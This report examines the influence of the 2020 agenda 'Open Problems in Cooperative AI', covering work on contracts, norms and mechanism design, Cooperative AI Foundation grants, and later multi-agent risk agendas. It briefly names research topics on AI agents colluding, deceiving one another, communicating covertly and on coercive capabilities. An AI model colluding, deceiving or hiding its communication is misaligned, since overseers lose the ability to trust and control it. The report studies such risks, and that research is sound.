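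Tewolde and colleagues also prove that, with contracts, cooperation can be an equilibrium if every player prefers it to an equilibrium of the original game. This guarantees less than the 2022 theorem, because universal defection, with everyone rejecting the contract, remains an equilibrium. They cite the 2024 journal version of the formal-contracts paper for the stronger result that some contracts can exclude inefficient outcomes, and for the drawback that rewards are divided unequally. Rewards were similarly unequal in their own experiment. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45.

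Other papers only mention formal contracts. Perrault and Wilder cite the agenda and a 2023 paper by Christoffersen and colleagues, almost certainly the conference version of *Get It in Writing*, as examples of the "mechanism design" viewpoint. They later list communication, reputation and commitment devices among the conditions that make cooperation easier. The agenda covers all three, but Perrault and Wilder credit other works for that discussion.

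### Where the agenda enters the chain

| Work | What it does with earlier work on contracts | Cites the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues, March 2020 | Lets agents bind themselves to actions | No, it came first |
| Christoffersen and colleagues, 2022 | Replaces binding actions with payments | No |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | Run formal contracts as a rival method and return to binding actions | Yes, four times |
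| Tewolde and colleagues, 2026 | Have language models write and accept contracts | No, only the *Nature* comment |
| Perrault and Wilder, 2026 | Mention formal contracts as an example | Yes, once |

The work on formal contracts meets the criteria for a sustained line of research, though less clearly than the Overcooked studies do. It spans four years, or six counting the study by Hughes and colleagues. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Tewolde and colleagues took part in the original work, but Zhu's group ran its training method and Tewolde's group tested the same kind of contract with new agents.

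The evidence of use is limited. No paper in the sample improves MOCA or extends the 2022 theorem. Tewolde and colleagues trace the idea of contracts to Ronald Coase's 1960 article on social cost, and they might have run a similar experiment without the work on learning agents.

In 2022 the question was whether contracts could make selfish learning agents cooperate. Because MOCA failed in Zhu and colleagues' test, the more pressing question became which contracts should be available to the agents. Tewolde and colleagues have partly addressed this by letting language models write the terms. So far this has worked only in games simple enough to describe with a small payoff table, so the problem that Christoffersen and colleagues raised about realistic settings remains open.

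This line of work began before the agenda was published in December 2020, and the 2022 paper that introduced formal contracts does not cite the agenda. Zhu and colleagues' paper is the first in the line to cite it, in support of ideas about conditional commitment rather than the contract model.

This research is more strongly connected to technical papers that share authors with the agenda than to the agenda itself, so a count of the agenda's citations would miss these connections. Zhu and colleagues name three earlier methods as similar to their own procedure. One, by De Jonge and Zhang, is for games in which players take turns. The other two come from the 2020 study by Hughes and colleagues and the work on Diplomacy by Kramár and colleagues, each of which shares three authors with the agenda. In the Diplomacy work, agents chose agreements by maximising the product of the players' expected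 rewards.

### The agenda's requests on commitment

Dafoe and colleagues asked for languages in which agents can write commitment contracts, but none of these papers provides a general one. Christoffersen and colleagues give a precise mathematical definition of contracts, but in their experiments the agents choose a single number. Zhu and colleagues let agents propose only definite actions. They leave richer promises, such as acting with certain probabilities, for future work. Tewolde and colleagues' models have more freedom, but only within small games whose actions the researchers defined in advance.

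The papers most closely match the agenda's requests for algorithms that find good commitments and for predictions of how others will respond. Differentiable commitment learning addresses both, because an agent improves its proposals by estimating how they affect whether others accept. MOCA also addresses both, because agents learn what each contract would be worth to them before they decide which ones to propose or accept. Only Zhu and colleagues connect their method with the agenda, and they refer to commitment in general, not to either request.

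No citing paper in the sample takes up the proposal to study particular domains such as disarmament. Tewolde and colleagues list two papers on disarmament games, but these date from 2017 and 2018, before the agenda. The experiments described in this section use abstract games, except for a simplified traffic merge in which an ambulance pays other cars to let it through.

The agenda also describes delegation to mediators. Zhu and colleagues compared their method with one that uses a trained mediator, and Tewolde and colleagues believe theirs is the first study to give language-model agents a mediator. Neither group cites the agenda for this idea.

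All three methods assume that something will enforce the agreement. In Christoffersen and colleagues' model, agents cannot break a contract, because the payments are part of their rewards. Zhu and colleagues' environment carries out accepted plans, and Tewolde and colleagues' games transfer the points automatically. Real agents would need a court, a payment platform or tamper-proof hardware to enforce their agreements. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Sun and colleagues on decentralised commitment devices, but only to explain what such devices are for. The agenda called smart contracts and trusted hardware promising but posed no question about them, so the lack of a citing paper on enforcement is weak evidence about the agenda's influence.

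## Papers on institutions that cite the agenda

The agenda's longest list of problems concerns institutions, but this section adds only one citing paper to the report's small, hand-picked sample, bringing it to ten works. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used machine learning to design a rule for sharing money and then let people vote on it. This section also describes three papers on norms and punishment that do not cite the agenda, although one shares an author with it. They are needed to judge whether research on norms forms a sustained line of work and how much of it was done by people who wrote the agenda.

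*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* divides institutions into decentralised and centralised ones. Norms and informal punishment are decentralised, because the members of a group enforce them on one another. Voting rules, taxes and auctions are centralised, because an authority sets the rules for everyone.

### A sharing rule designed to win votes

In Koster and colleagues' game, four players receive coins each round and privately decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players. In the most unequal version, one player gets 10 coins per round and the other three get 2 each.

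The researchers started with three rules from political philosophy. A strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. A libertarian rule pays each player 1.6 times what that player put in. A liberal egalitarian rule looks at the share of their coins that players gave, so someone who gave 2 out of 2 receives as much as someone who gave 10 out of 10. If the three poorer players give everything, the richer player ends the round with these totals, including any coins kept:

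| Rule | Richer player gives 0 | Gives 5 | Gives 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 12.4 | 9.4 | 6.4 |
| Libertarian | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 10 | 7.5 | 6.4 |

The richer player gains from contributing only under the libertarian rule. But when everyone contributes everything, that rule pays each poorer player 3.2 coins, compared with 6.4 under the other two rules. To be popular, a rule has to help the poorer players without making the richer one stop contributing.

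To find one, Koster and colleagues recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate their contributions and votes. They then trained another network to design a rule that would win as many of these simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which rule to play under again for money.

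The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. In the most unequal version, it won 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is not reliably different from an even split. The AI's rule rewarded players according to the share of their coins they gave, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half.

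The researchers also trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund themselves. The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), reports that the AI's rule was more popular than these human referees, who tended to reward poorer players too little for giving a large part of what they had. It warns that a method based on majority votes could neglect minorities, and it opposes letting AI make policy without people.

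Koster and colleagues also tested whether the human data had been necessary. They cite the Overcooked study by Strouse and colleagues and a 2020 study of AI-designed taxes as signs that it might not have been. They trained a rival rule on simulated players who only maximised their own earnings, and 57.2% of participants preferred the rule based on human behaviour. When players had unequal endowments, the rival rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off.

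### One citation and a close match in subject

Koster and colleagues cite the agenda in their introduction as general motivation. It is the last of five references for the statement that AI research needs new methods in which people and artificial agents interact, and they could remove it without changing the sentence.

The experiment nevertheless closely matches the agenda's proposal that people set an institution's goals and AI designs it. In the sharing game, people supply the goal by voting, and the AI designs the rule. But Koster and colleagues list three other works, and not the agenda, as the earlier approaches they extend.

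Dafoe and colleagues also asked how much transparency people would give up for better performance. Koster and colleagues gave their network no memory of earlier rounds so that they could plot its whole rule as a simple surface, and the rule still won. They asked participants which of the two rules was more transparent or predictable. The study collected evidence on the agenda's question but did not link it to the agenda.

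The two documents share no authors, but the agenda's acknowledgements thank Matthew Botvinick and "especially" Christopher Summerfield, who both co-wrote the paper on the sharing game. Recruitment for the experiments took about eight months, so it must have begun by May 2021, at most five months after the agenda appeared. Summerfield and Botvinick may have taken the idea from a draft of the agenda, or they may have suggested it for the agenda, since the acknowledgements don't record who contributed which idea.

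### Research on norms that does not cite the agenda

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) studied how norms can arise among agents that each learn alone. In one of their two games, sixteen agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by planting only one colour. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. Agents can punish one another with a beam that freezes its target and, on a second hit, takes away 10 points.

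Every agent sees all the punishments in the game and uses them to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The agent receives a bonus for punishing behaviour that its classifier predicts the group would punish, and a penalty for punishing anything else. In the main experiments, the penalty is twice as large as the bonus. This magnifies small patterns, so if a few agents happen to punish those who plant green, the others learn to do so too.

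With the classifier, the most common colour came to cover more than half of the berry sites on average, and the agents earned more, even after subtracting the harm from punishment. The gain came from a change in what they punished, since they did not punish less overall. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred.

The blue berries are relevant to the agenda's request for algorithms that predict which norms will have the best properties. Vinitsky and colleagues write that they cannot fully explain how their agents select a norm, and that in some games the agents might adopt only harmful ones. They also suggest that human drivers and self-driving cars could sanction each other by honking. But no people took part in their experiments, so the agenda's question about how mixed groups of people and machines enforce norms remained open.

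Joel Leibo co-wrote both this paper and the agenda, but the paper doesn't cite the agenda. A revised version with references from 2022 cites neither the agenda nor the *Nature* comment.

In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) point out that real agents cannot always observe every punishment. They propose that agents instead learn which authority a group follows. They argue that punishment turns a problem of cooperation into one of coordination, because members must agree on what to punish. A chief, a council of elders or a court can settle this by announcing which behaviour is wrong.

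In one experiment, a newcomer run by a language model joins a farming village where one or more chieftains announce which fruit to harvest. The newcomer has an added module that predicts, for each possible action, whether the villagers would criticise it and whether each chieftain would. The module then gives more weight to the chieftains whose judgments match the villagers'. When the whole village followed one chieftain, the newcomer with the module harvested the right fruit at least 90% of the time in every setting, while one without it often failed to. When five villagers all ignored the only chieftain, the newcomer with the module learned to ignore him too.

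The village is a limited test of cooperation. The villagers followed fixed scripts, each setting had only three trials, and the researchers told the agents that the community did better if everyone harvested the same crop. Still, a newcomer who has to work out a group's norms is close to one of the agenda's goals, agents that can apply norms with new partners. Sarkar and colleagues do not cite the agenda, and refer readers to the 2023 survey by Du, Leibo and others for a broad review of cooperation among learning agents. Strouse and colleagues had used the agenda for a similar purpose in 2021, so a newer survey can easily take its place.

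*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) treats punishment as a loss that agents should avoid when it does no good. Each agent first learns which actions by others would reduce its own reward most. It then punishes more harmful actions more severely, and punishes less often if earlier punishments have not reduced the other agent's defections.

Tang and colleagues compared this method with several others, including one they call CNM, the name Vinitsky and colleagues gave their agent. In a game where two agents collect coins and lose points when their partner takes a coin of their colour, the CNM agents ended up punishing everything and collecting no coins. This is understandable given the design of the bonus. Once both agents punish constantly, their classifiers predict punishment, so each further punishment earns a bonus. With only two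 players, there is also no wider group to correct the pattern. Tang and colleagues' own method did well in this game and three others, but they acknowledge that all their environments are fairly simple.

Tang and colleagues do not cite the agenda. For CNM, they cite a 2022 paper by Yaman, Leibo and others rather than the one by Vinitsky and colleagues, so a search for papers that cite Vinitsky and colleagues would miss this test of a method with the same name and a matching description.

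*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation of how language models govern shared resources. Only the most powerful models managed a resource sustainably, and even the best survived in fewer than 54% of runs. Without communication, agents overused the resource by 22%. Asking them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did extended survival by four months. This study is not counted among the citing papers in the sample.

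### Decentralised and centralised institutions compared

No work in this small sample cites the agenda specifically on centralised or decentralised institutions. On the centralised side, the paper by Koster and colleagues and Baumann's thesis both concern mechanism design. On the decentralised side, the closest are a paper by Kumar and colleagues, which includes a game with paid punishment, and one by Perrault and Wilder, which includes a test of reputation. All four cite the agenda only as general motivation.

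The sample contains no citing paper on bargaining protocols, the axioms of social choice, or the relative benefits of different reputation mechanisms.

### A series on norms and a series on mechanism design

The research on norms passes the four tests of a sustained line. Vinitsky and colleagues adapted the Clean Up game, which Edward Hughes, Leibo and others introduced in 2018, and the berry game, which Raphael Koster (sometimes spelled Köster) and colleagues published in October 2020. Sarkar and colleagues then tried to remove the need for public punishment. Tang and colleagues ran CNM and used a foraging game from a 2022 paper by Koster, Leibo and others. The line spans eight years if it starts with Clean Up.

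Tang and colleagues count as outsiders, since none of them took part in the earlier work. Sarkar and colleagues are a less clear case, because Gillian Hadfield is on that team and also co-wrote the 2022 paper that introduced the foraging game. The research question has also become more precise since 2021, when it was whether learning agents could develop norms at all. Later papers study how a newcomer can tell which authority a group accepts, and when punishment is worthwhile.

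*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) and *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) also list Vinitsky and colleagues in their references, but a reference alone does not count as use.

This line of research predates the agenda. Clean Up dates from 2018, and Dafoe and colleagues cite the paper that introduced it when they describe existing work on how norms emerge.

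The mechanism-design series is weaker. It also began before the agenda: *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) describes a planner that learns which incentives lead other agents to cooperate, and Baumann's thesis uses the same approach. In April 2020 Zheng and colleagues used simulated workers to design taxes, and the agenda cites their study as an example of the research it proposes on AI-designed institutions. Koster and colleagues then used real voters. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research, including work on auctions and taxes.

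The series is a promising start but does not yet pass all four tests. It is long enough, and it progresses from rules that work for simulated agents to rules that people prefer. It does less well on the tests of use and outsiders. Koster and colleagues tested the assumption in earlier work that simulated rational players are enough, but they used their own game. The 2025 review shares five of its nine authors with the paper on the sharing game. No paper in the sample from outside that group uses the voting method, although the data are public.

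### What author overlap can mean

The agenda's authors were most involved in the research on norms before they published the agenda.

| Work on norms | Number of authors | Also wrote the agenda | Cites the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, 2018 | 12 | 4 | No, it came first |
| Berry game, October 2020 | 10 | 4 | No, it came first |
| Vinitsky and colleagues, 2021 | 6 | 1 | No |
| Sarkar and colleagues, 2024 | 6 | 0 | No |
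| Tang and colleagues, 2026 | 4 | 0 | No |

Hughes, Leibo, Kevin McKee and Thore Graepel worked on both of the earlier studies. Only Leibo took part in the 2021 paper.

When people who wrote an agenda later publish on its problems, they may have used the agenda to choose projects and recruit colleagues. Or the agenda may have described work they had already begun and would have continued anyway. A paper's subject and authorship fit both explanations equally well.

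Evidence from before the agenda can help to distinguish these explanations. Four of the agenda's authors had worked on games of this kind since 2018. Follow-through would be the better explanation if they had never worked on norms before 2020 and then published several papers on them. The agenda also asked for research on groups that include people, but Vinitsky and colleagues continued with groups of artificial agents in games adapted from earlier studies. Together with the missing citation, this suggests a programme that was already under way.

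The missing citation is the weakest of these clues, because people may not think to cite an agenda they helped write. In the sample, the only citation for a named problem comes from outsiders, Zhu and colleagues. The Overcooked and Melting Pot papers, which share authors with the agenda, don't cite it this way. Outsiders may have more reason to cite an agenda when they explain their question, since they can't point to their own earlier papers.

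Melting Pot is more likely to have been prompted by the agenda, because it fits the agenda's call for training environments, but it may have been planned before the agenda was published.

It is safer to count papers that share an author with the agenda separately from those that don't. Leaving them out would miss any real follow-through, while including them all may credit the agenda with work that would have happened without it. Even a paper with no shared authors may come from the same circle. The paper on the sharing game shares no authors with the agenda, but at least three of its authors had recently written papers with people who wrote the agenda. Koster and Botvinick wrote the berry-game paper with four of the agenda's authors two months before the agenda appeared, and Andrea Tacchetti had worked with Graepel and Yoram Bachrach on the 2020 Diplomacy paper.

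Tang and colleagues are more clearly independent of that circle, but their paper shows the influence of the earlier experiments rather than of the agenda. Leibo has also kept working on institutions. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), a study of self-government in GovSim, cites an April 2026 paper he co-wrote on elected leaders in groups of language models. That subject would fit the agenda well, but it would also be a natural next step for someone who had studied norms and sanctions since 2018.

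## Funding, workshops and later agendas

An agenda can shape a field even if few researchers cite it for a particular problem. People may raise money under its name, organise events on its subject or write further agendas using its terms. Such activity does not imply that anyone has solved the agenda's problems. For the 2020 agenda, there is far more evidence of these uses than of use in research, since only one of the ten citing works described so far connects its own question to a specific problem in the agenda.

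### The $15 million foundation

GovAI states on its page for *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that the paper "resulted in" the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation confirms the $15 million sum but gives the *Nature* comment a larger part. An early version of its website dates the foundation's announcement to the comment's publication on 4 May 2021, less than five months after the agenda appeared, and names the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, as the funder. The foundation now credits the commitment to Macroscopic Ventures, apparently the same funder under a later name. Norman and Hammond (2025), in *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*, credit "two influential papers" with launching the field. They do not name the papers, but Graepel co-wrote both the agenda and the comment.

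The timing fits GovAI's claim, but GovAI is not an independent source. Allan Dafoe, the agenda's first author, is both GovAI's president and a trustee of the foundation. Graepel is also a trustee, and Joel Leibo, Edward Hughes and Kate Larson are advisers, so five of the agenda's eight authors have roles there. Two more trustees, Eric Horvitz and Gillian Hadfield, co-wrote the *Nature* comment.

Another trustee, Jesse Clifton, wrote a separate agenda on cooperation and conflict in 2020 and now works for Macroscopic Ventures. His role makes it harder to attribute the foundation's existence to a single paper. A funder already concerned about conflict between AI systems might have paid for a similar organisation without "Open Problems in Cooperative AI". Letters or board minutes from before December 2020 could show whether the funder had such plans.

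### Grants by cluster

The foundation judges projects by their importance, tractability and neglectedness ("Is this work likely to be done anyway?"). It also favours skills that help cooperation more than they help deception or coercion. The agenda had asked which skills those are, but the foundation refers readers to a seminar for a fuller discussion. This is apparently one that Clifton gave with Sammy Martin in March 2022.

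The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements* page describes its first major grant, $500,000 for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University. The lab, led by Vincent Conitzer, develops game theory for advanced AI agents. The Center on Emerging Risk Research promised the lab another $3 million directly.

The Cooperative AI Foundation had published twelve grants by December 2024. In July 2025 it added five and mentioned four more that it had not yet described. The seventeen published grants total $3.7 million at approximate exchange rates, about a quarter of the original commitment. FOCAL's $3.5 million from the two sources is nearly as much.

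The table groups the foundation's grants by the agenda's clusters, counting each grant once under its main subject. The foundation does not sort its grants this way, so the groupings are based on the project summaries.

| Cluster | Grants | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 5 | Defining intention; how people judge whether an agent is helping or hindering |
| Communication | 2 | Negotiation by language models; AI support for humanitarian negotiators |
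| Commitment | 1 | A leader who commits to a strategy that makes others cooperate |
| Institutions | 2 | Combining people's preferences; norms among self-interested agents |
| Several or none | 7 | FOCAL; a Melting Pot contest; measures of cooperation; AI's coercive capabilities |

Another reader could put several of these projects in different categories. For example, the project on intention also studies how agents might reward or punish one another for reliable signals, which would fit under institutions. The low count for commitment is also misleading, because FOCAL's work on game theory may cover it.

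Some grants address problems named in the agenda that none of the citing papers in the sample takes up. Ariel Procaccia of Harvard received $233,264 to study how an AI system should act for a group whose members want different things. This is a problem in social choice, which the agenda covers under institutions. One of his two approaches assigns each member a utility for each option, a number for how much that person values it, and chooses the option with the highest product of utilities. Suppose option A gives two people utilities of 4 and 1, and option B gives them 2 and 3. B wins, with a product of 6 against 4. If the first person's utilities are multiplied by ten, B still wins, by 60 to 40. Adding the utilities would give a tie at 5 before the change, but A would win by 41 to 23 after it. Using the product therefore avoids having to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

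Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, received 639,830 Swedish kronor to develop measures of AI systems' coercive capabilities. The agenda's chapter on possible harms had called for environments that reveal such capabilities, but neither project summary mentions the agenda.

The Cooperative AI Foundation has since moved away from simply promoting cooperation. In its strategy for 2024, it wrote that it wanted to "control" cooperation rather than "encourage" it, because cooperation between AI systems is sometimes undesirable. In its next round, described in *Research Grants 2025*, it gave highest priority to understanding and evaluating AI systems' capabilities and propensities relevant to cooperation. "Understanding" here means researchers' knowledge of AI systems, whereas the agenda's cluster of the same name is about agents' knowledge of the world and one another.

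### Workshops, contests and seminars

After the 2020 workshop, the foundation planned more workshops at major AI conferences, including NeurIPS. Its records describe contests at NeurIPS in 2023 and 2024. The 2023 contest used new games built on Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent tests from 2021, to test coordination, bargaining, and enforcement or commitment. It drew 672 submissions from 117 teams. The 2024 Concordia Contest drew 878 submissions from 197 participants (Tilli 2025, *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*).

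Summer schools and retreats have been more regular. Tilli reports that 74% of those at the 2024 summer school said it had increased their motivation to pursue a career in cooperative AI. Most participants in a retreat for senior researchers that year said it had led to new collaborations. The Cooperative AI Foundation has also posted about summer schools in 2025 and 2026, a retreat on how AI can help people cooperate, and a 2026 workshop on AI and democracy. That retreat and the workshop concern the agenda's aim of using AI to improve human cooperation, which the citing papers on game-playing agents barely discuss.

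The seminar programme is a better record of topics. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists seven seminars from 2022 and fifteen from June 2025 to November 2026. Hughes and Leibo gave two of the seven. None of the later speakers wrote the agenda, so the series no longer depends on its authors to present the research. All four clusters appear among the later titles:

- Understanding: cooperation based on a theory of mind.
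- Communication: how AI agents persuade and deceive one another.
- Commitment: "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how agents play a game that leave no party worse off.
- Institutions: reputation, democratic deliberation, and Raphael Köster's work on designing rules with models of human behaviour.

Other talks cover subjects that were marginal in the agenda, such as how to audit groups of agents for collusion. The titles show only the general subject, not whether the speaker had read the agenda.

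### Agendas before and after

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes two of the agendas that competed with the 2020 agenda from the start. Clifton's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, sets out research directions on cooperation and conflict in the context of transformative AI. Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, or ARCHES, considers what happens when people delegate decisions to AI systems and who is responsible for the results. Later work on conflict between AI systems could be based on any of the three agendas.

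*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) proposed a narrower programme, which is to develop game theory for highly advanced AI agents that differ from the agents game theorists usually study. The programme keeps the 2020 agenda's interest in cooperation but organises the research around one discipline instead of four capabilities. In a January 2022 seminar, Conitzer had argued that AI agents may cooperate better if they don't resemble people. Later funders cite the 2023 paper when they discuss properties of AI agents, such as being easy to copy, inspect and simulate, that create new problems of trust but also new solutions.

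*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the clusters with a classification of failures. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. Seven risk factors can contribute to these failures, including unequal information, commitment problems and weak security.

The 44 authors include Hughes, Leibo and Larson from the 2020 agenda, along with Clifton, Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld. The foundation published the report, which joins the small, hand-picked sample as its eleventh citing work. Its opening chapters cite the agenda three times:

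| Place | Cited with | What the citation supports | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Four other works, including ARCHES | Aligned agents may still conflict if their principals' interests differ | Borrowed concept |
| Related work | Three other works | A field with earlier agendas exists | General motivation |
| Definition of conflict | Three other works | AI could help to resolve conflicts | General motivation |

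Hammond and colleagues first cite the agenda for its central distinction, between alignment and cooperation. After citing it a second time, they say that earlier agendas focused on capabilities, while they focus on the mechanisms of failure and also cover collusion. The contrast on collusion is too strong, because Dafoe and colleagues had already discussed price-fixing algorithms in their chapter on harms. Hammond and colleagues gave collusion more prominence by making it one of their three main headings.

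Hammond and colleagues also tested some of the failures themselves. In one experiment, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The agenda had used the side of the road as an example of a convention, and the experiment tests a similar case in a way that other researchers can repeat with newer models.

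In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation announced a $10 million fund with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. Grants can run to $1 million each over one or two years, according to its *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. The research programme, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, has four new clusters: test environments, the science of agent networks, infrastructure for agents, and oversight and control. The funders say that three recent papers, including the 2025 report, inspired the call. They cite the 2020 agenda as general motivation, listing it with Clifton's agenda and ARCHES among thirteen earlier works that these papers build on.

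The agenda's subjects survive under the new headings:

| Agenda cluster | Hammond and colleagues, 2025 | Joint fund, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Modelling other agents, as a remedy for miscoordination | No heading of its own |
| Communication | A remedy for miscoordination; deception, under unequal information | New and covert forms of communication between agents |
| Commitment | A risk factor, "commitment and trust" | Credible commitments without outside enforcement |
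| Institutions | Norms, conventions and institutions, as remedies | Reputation, dispute resolution and mechanism design |

Some problems named in the agenda have become more specific. The agenda asked for comparisons of reputation mechanisms, while the 2026 funders ask what behaviour should count towards an AI agent's reputation and how to stop agents from manipulating it. The funders are also especially interested in promises that depend on each other, the kind the agenda used to resolve the Prisoner's Dilemma.

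The fund excludes AI that helps people cooperate with one another, which was half of the agenda's original purpose, although the Cooperative AI Foundation has supported such work through a separate grant area. It also excludes "toy systems", meaning simple games with no credible way to extend the results to frontier AI agents in realistic settings. Much of the research described under the four clusters would not qualify unless it added a credible way to do this.

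The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *Chief Executive Officer*, a 2026 job advertisement, that even its basic understanding of cooperative AI may need to evolve. Its new chief executive comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and was due to start in October 2026, according to the foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*.

### How agenda-setting papers take effect

The foundation's early emphasis on contests and benchmarks fits a recent account of how research agendas change. In *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, Yang, Li and Liu (2026) examined 191 papers arguing for a view or a new direction, all submitted to the two conferences' position tracks. A language model classified 74.9% as proposals to adjust an existing practice and 17.3% as proposals for a new direction. A person who classified the papers without seeing the model's answers agreed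 with it 81% of the time.

Yang and colleagues compared these papers with well-known work that had redirected machine learning. They found that the influential papers usually gave others something new to build on, test or contest, such as a benchmark, a data set or a plan for experiments. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) was the closest to a pure position paper. It sorted safety problems into five categories and proposed experiments for each.

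This comparison is weak evidence of causation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a few famous successes by hand, and they did not look for papers that introduced a benchmark and were ignored. Reviewers in the 2025 sample also did not give higher scores to papers with a closer link to data or experiments.

If the pattern is real, it would help explain the 2020 agenda's mixed record. Dafoe and colleagues called for environments in which researchers could train and measure cooperative skills, but did not provide one. Melting Pot, the two contests and the 2025 driving experiment came later. A researcher could use any of these without reading the agenda, and would naturally cite the tool rather than the agenda.

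### What programmatic uptake is worth

A sceptic could argue that the agenda gave the field a name and some money but has had only a shallow influence on research. Every sign of uptake described here could exist without progress on any of the problems it named. The money was committed within five months, before the agenda could have produced results. People who wrote the founding papers oversee the foundation that promotes those papers. Many grants went to established researchers who already worked on related subjects and might have continued anyway. The foundation's evidence of success consists largely of attendance, applications and participants' opinions, and Tilli concedes that it is too early to judge many of the grants' long-term effects. The newest funding programme has dropped the four clusters and mentions the agenda in a list of thirteen works.

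A defender can reply that this is the wrong standard, because the agenda's extended abstract recommends "focused research conversations" across existing areas, and those conversations took place. The foundation has funded computer scientists, psychologists and peace researchers, brought some of them together at retreats, and trained students who may not publish their main results for years. Counting citations would miss most of this work, because people don't cite an agenda for introducing them to a future co-author. Later agendas changed the headings because the technology changed, and keeping the original headings through five years of rapid progress might have been a sign of stagnation.

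The agenda asked for conversations, but almost any well-funded series of events will produce some, so conversations alone are too low a standard for success. Calling them productive requires evidence that they led to research that others used and that would not otherwise have happened. Records of individual grants can provide some of this evidence.

GovSim, the simulation of how language models govern shared resources, shows what such a chain looks like:

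1. The agenda helped to create the foundation, according to GovAI.
2. The foundation gave Max Kleiman-Weiner of the University of Washington $293,574 for 2024 to 2026 to study how norms emerge among AI agents. The grant summary names GovSim as one of the environments the project would develop.
3. *Cooperate or Collapse*, the paper that introduced GovSim, appeared in 2024.
4. A 2026 study of agents that adapt their own institutions used GovSim.

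The third link is the weakest because the paper came out the year the grant began, so the team may have built GovSim before the money arrived. The paper's acknowledgements and the original proposal could show whether it did. The fourth link would still have to pass the tests of use and outsiders.

DeepMind built the Melting Pot suite in 2021, two years before the foundation's $134,175 grant for the 2023 contest. The grant therefore can't explain why the suite exists, but it helps explain why 117 teams trained agents for games based on it. The contest provides evidence of use that the citing papers don't, though its $10,000 prize pool may have attracted teams with no further interest in cooperation.

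A grant can also go to someone who already worked on the topic. Eugene Vinitsky, who led the 2021 study of agents that learn norms from punishment, received $150,974 in 2024 to study how agents learn the norms and preferences of new partners. Even if a paper from that project has clear links to the foundation's money, the agenda's problems and later users, Vinitsky might have written it with other funding.

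Comparing the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection would help with this last difficulty. In its first round, the foundation chose 16 doctoral fellows from 150 applicants. An analyst could count how many people in each of the two groups later published work on the agenda's problems that others used. If the groups did equally well, the fellowships probably made little difference to the research.

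## The same problems pursued without citing the agenda

Counting citations understates the agenda's influence if some researchers used it without citing it, and overstates that influence if others cited the agenda in work they would have done anyway. Reading the citing papers more closely cannot correct either error, because most of the evidence is not in them.

### Influence without credit, and credit without influence

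A doctoral student may get a thesis topic from a supervisor who read the agenda, without ever learning that the topic came from there. Conversely, a researcher who has worked on bargaining for ten years may cite the agenda's call for such research, even though it didn't influence their choice of question.

The errors can partly cancel out in the total. In an invented example, 30 papers cite the agenda for a named problem, but 20 of them would exist without it. Another 15 papers exist because of the agenda but don't cite it. The agenda therefore led to 25 papers, which is close to the citation count of 30, even though only 10 of the citing papers are among those 25.

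Measuring the agenda's influence requires knowing what research on cooperation would look like without it. Nobody can observe that, but an analyst can estimate it by looking at similar problems that the agenda left out. Suppose papers on the agenda's problems rose from 40 a year before December 2020 to 100 a year afterwards, while papers on the similar problems rose from 40 to 80. Without the agenda, papers on its problems would probably have risen to about 80 a year too, so its estimated effect is 20 papers a year, not 60.

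This method, known as difference in differences, assumes that work on both groups of problems would have grown at the same rate without the agenda. The assumption is more believable if work on both grew at similar rates before 2020, and if the analyst chose the comparison problems before looking at the later papers.

The agenda's breadth makes suitable comparison problems hard to find. Games of pure conflict, which the agenda urged researchers to look beyond, would be a flawed comparison. A researcher who gives up poker to study negotiation lowers the count for one and raises the count for the other, so the comparison would count that move twice. The agenda's subjects may also have been gaining popularity already, so faster growth after 2020 would be weak evidence that the agenda caused it.

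### What happens to proposals for future work

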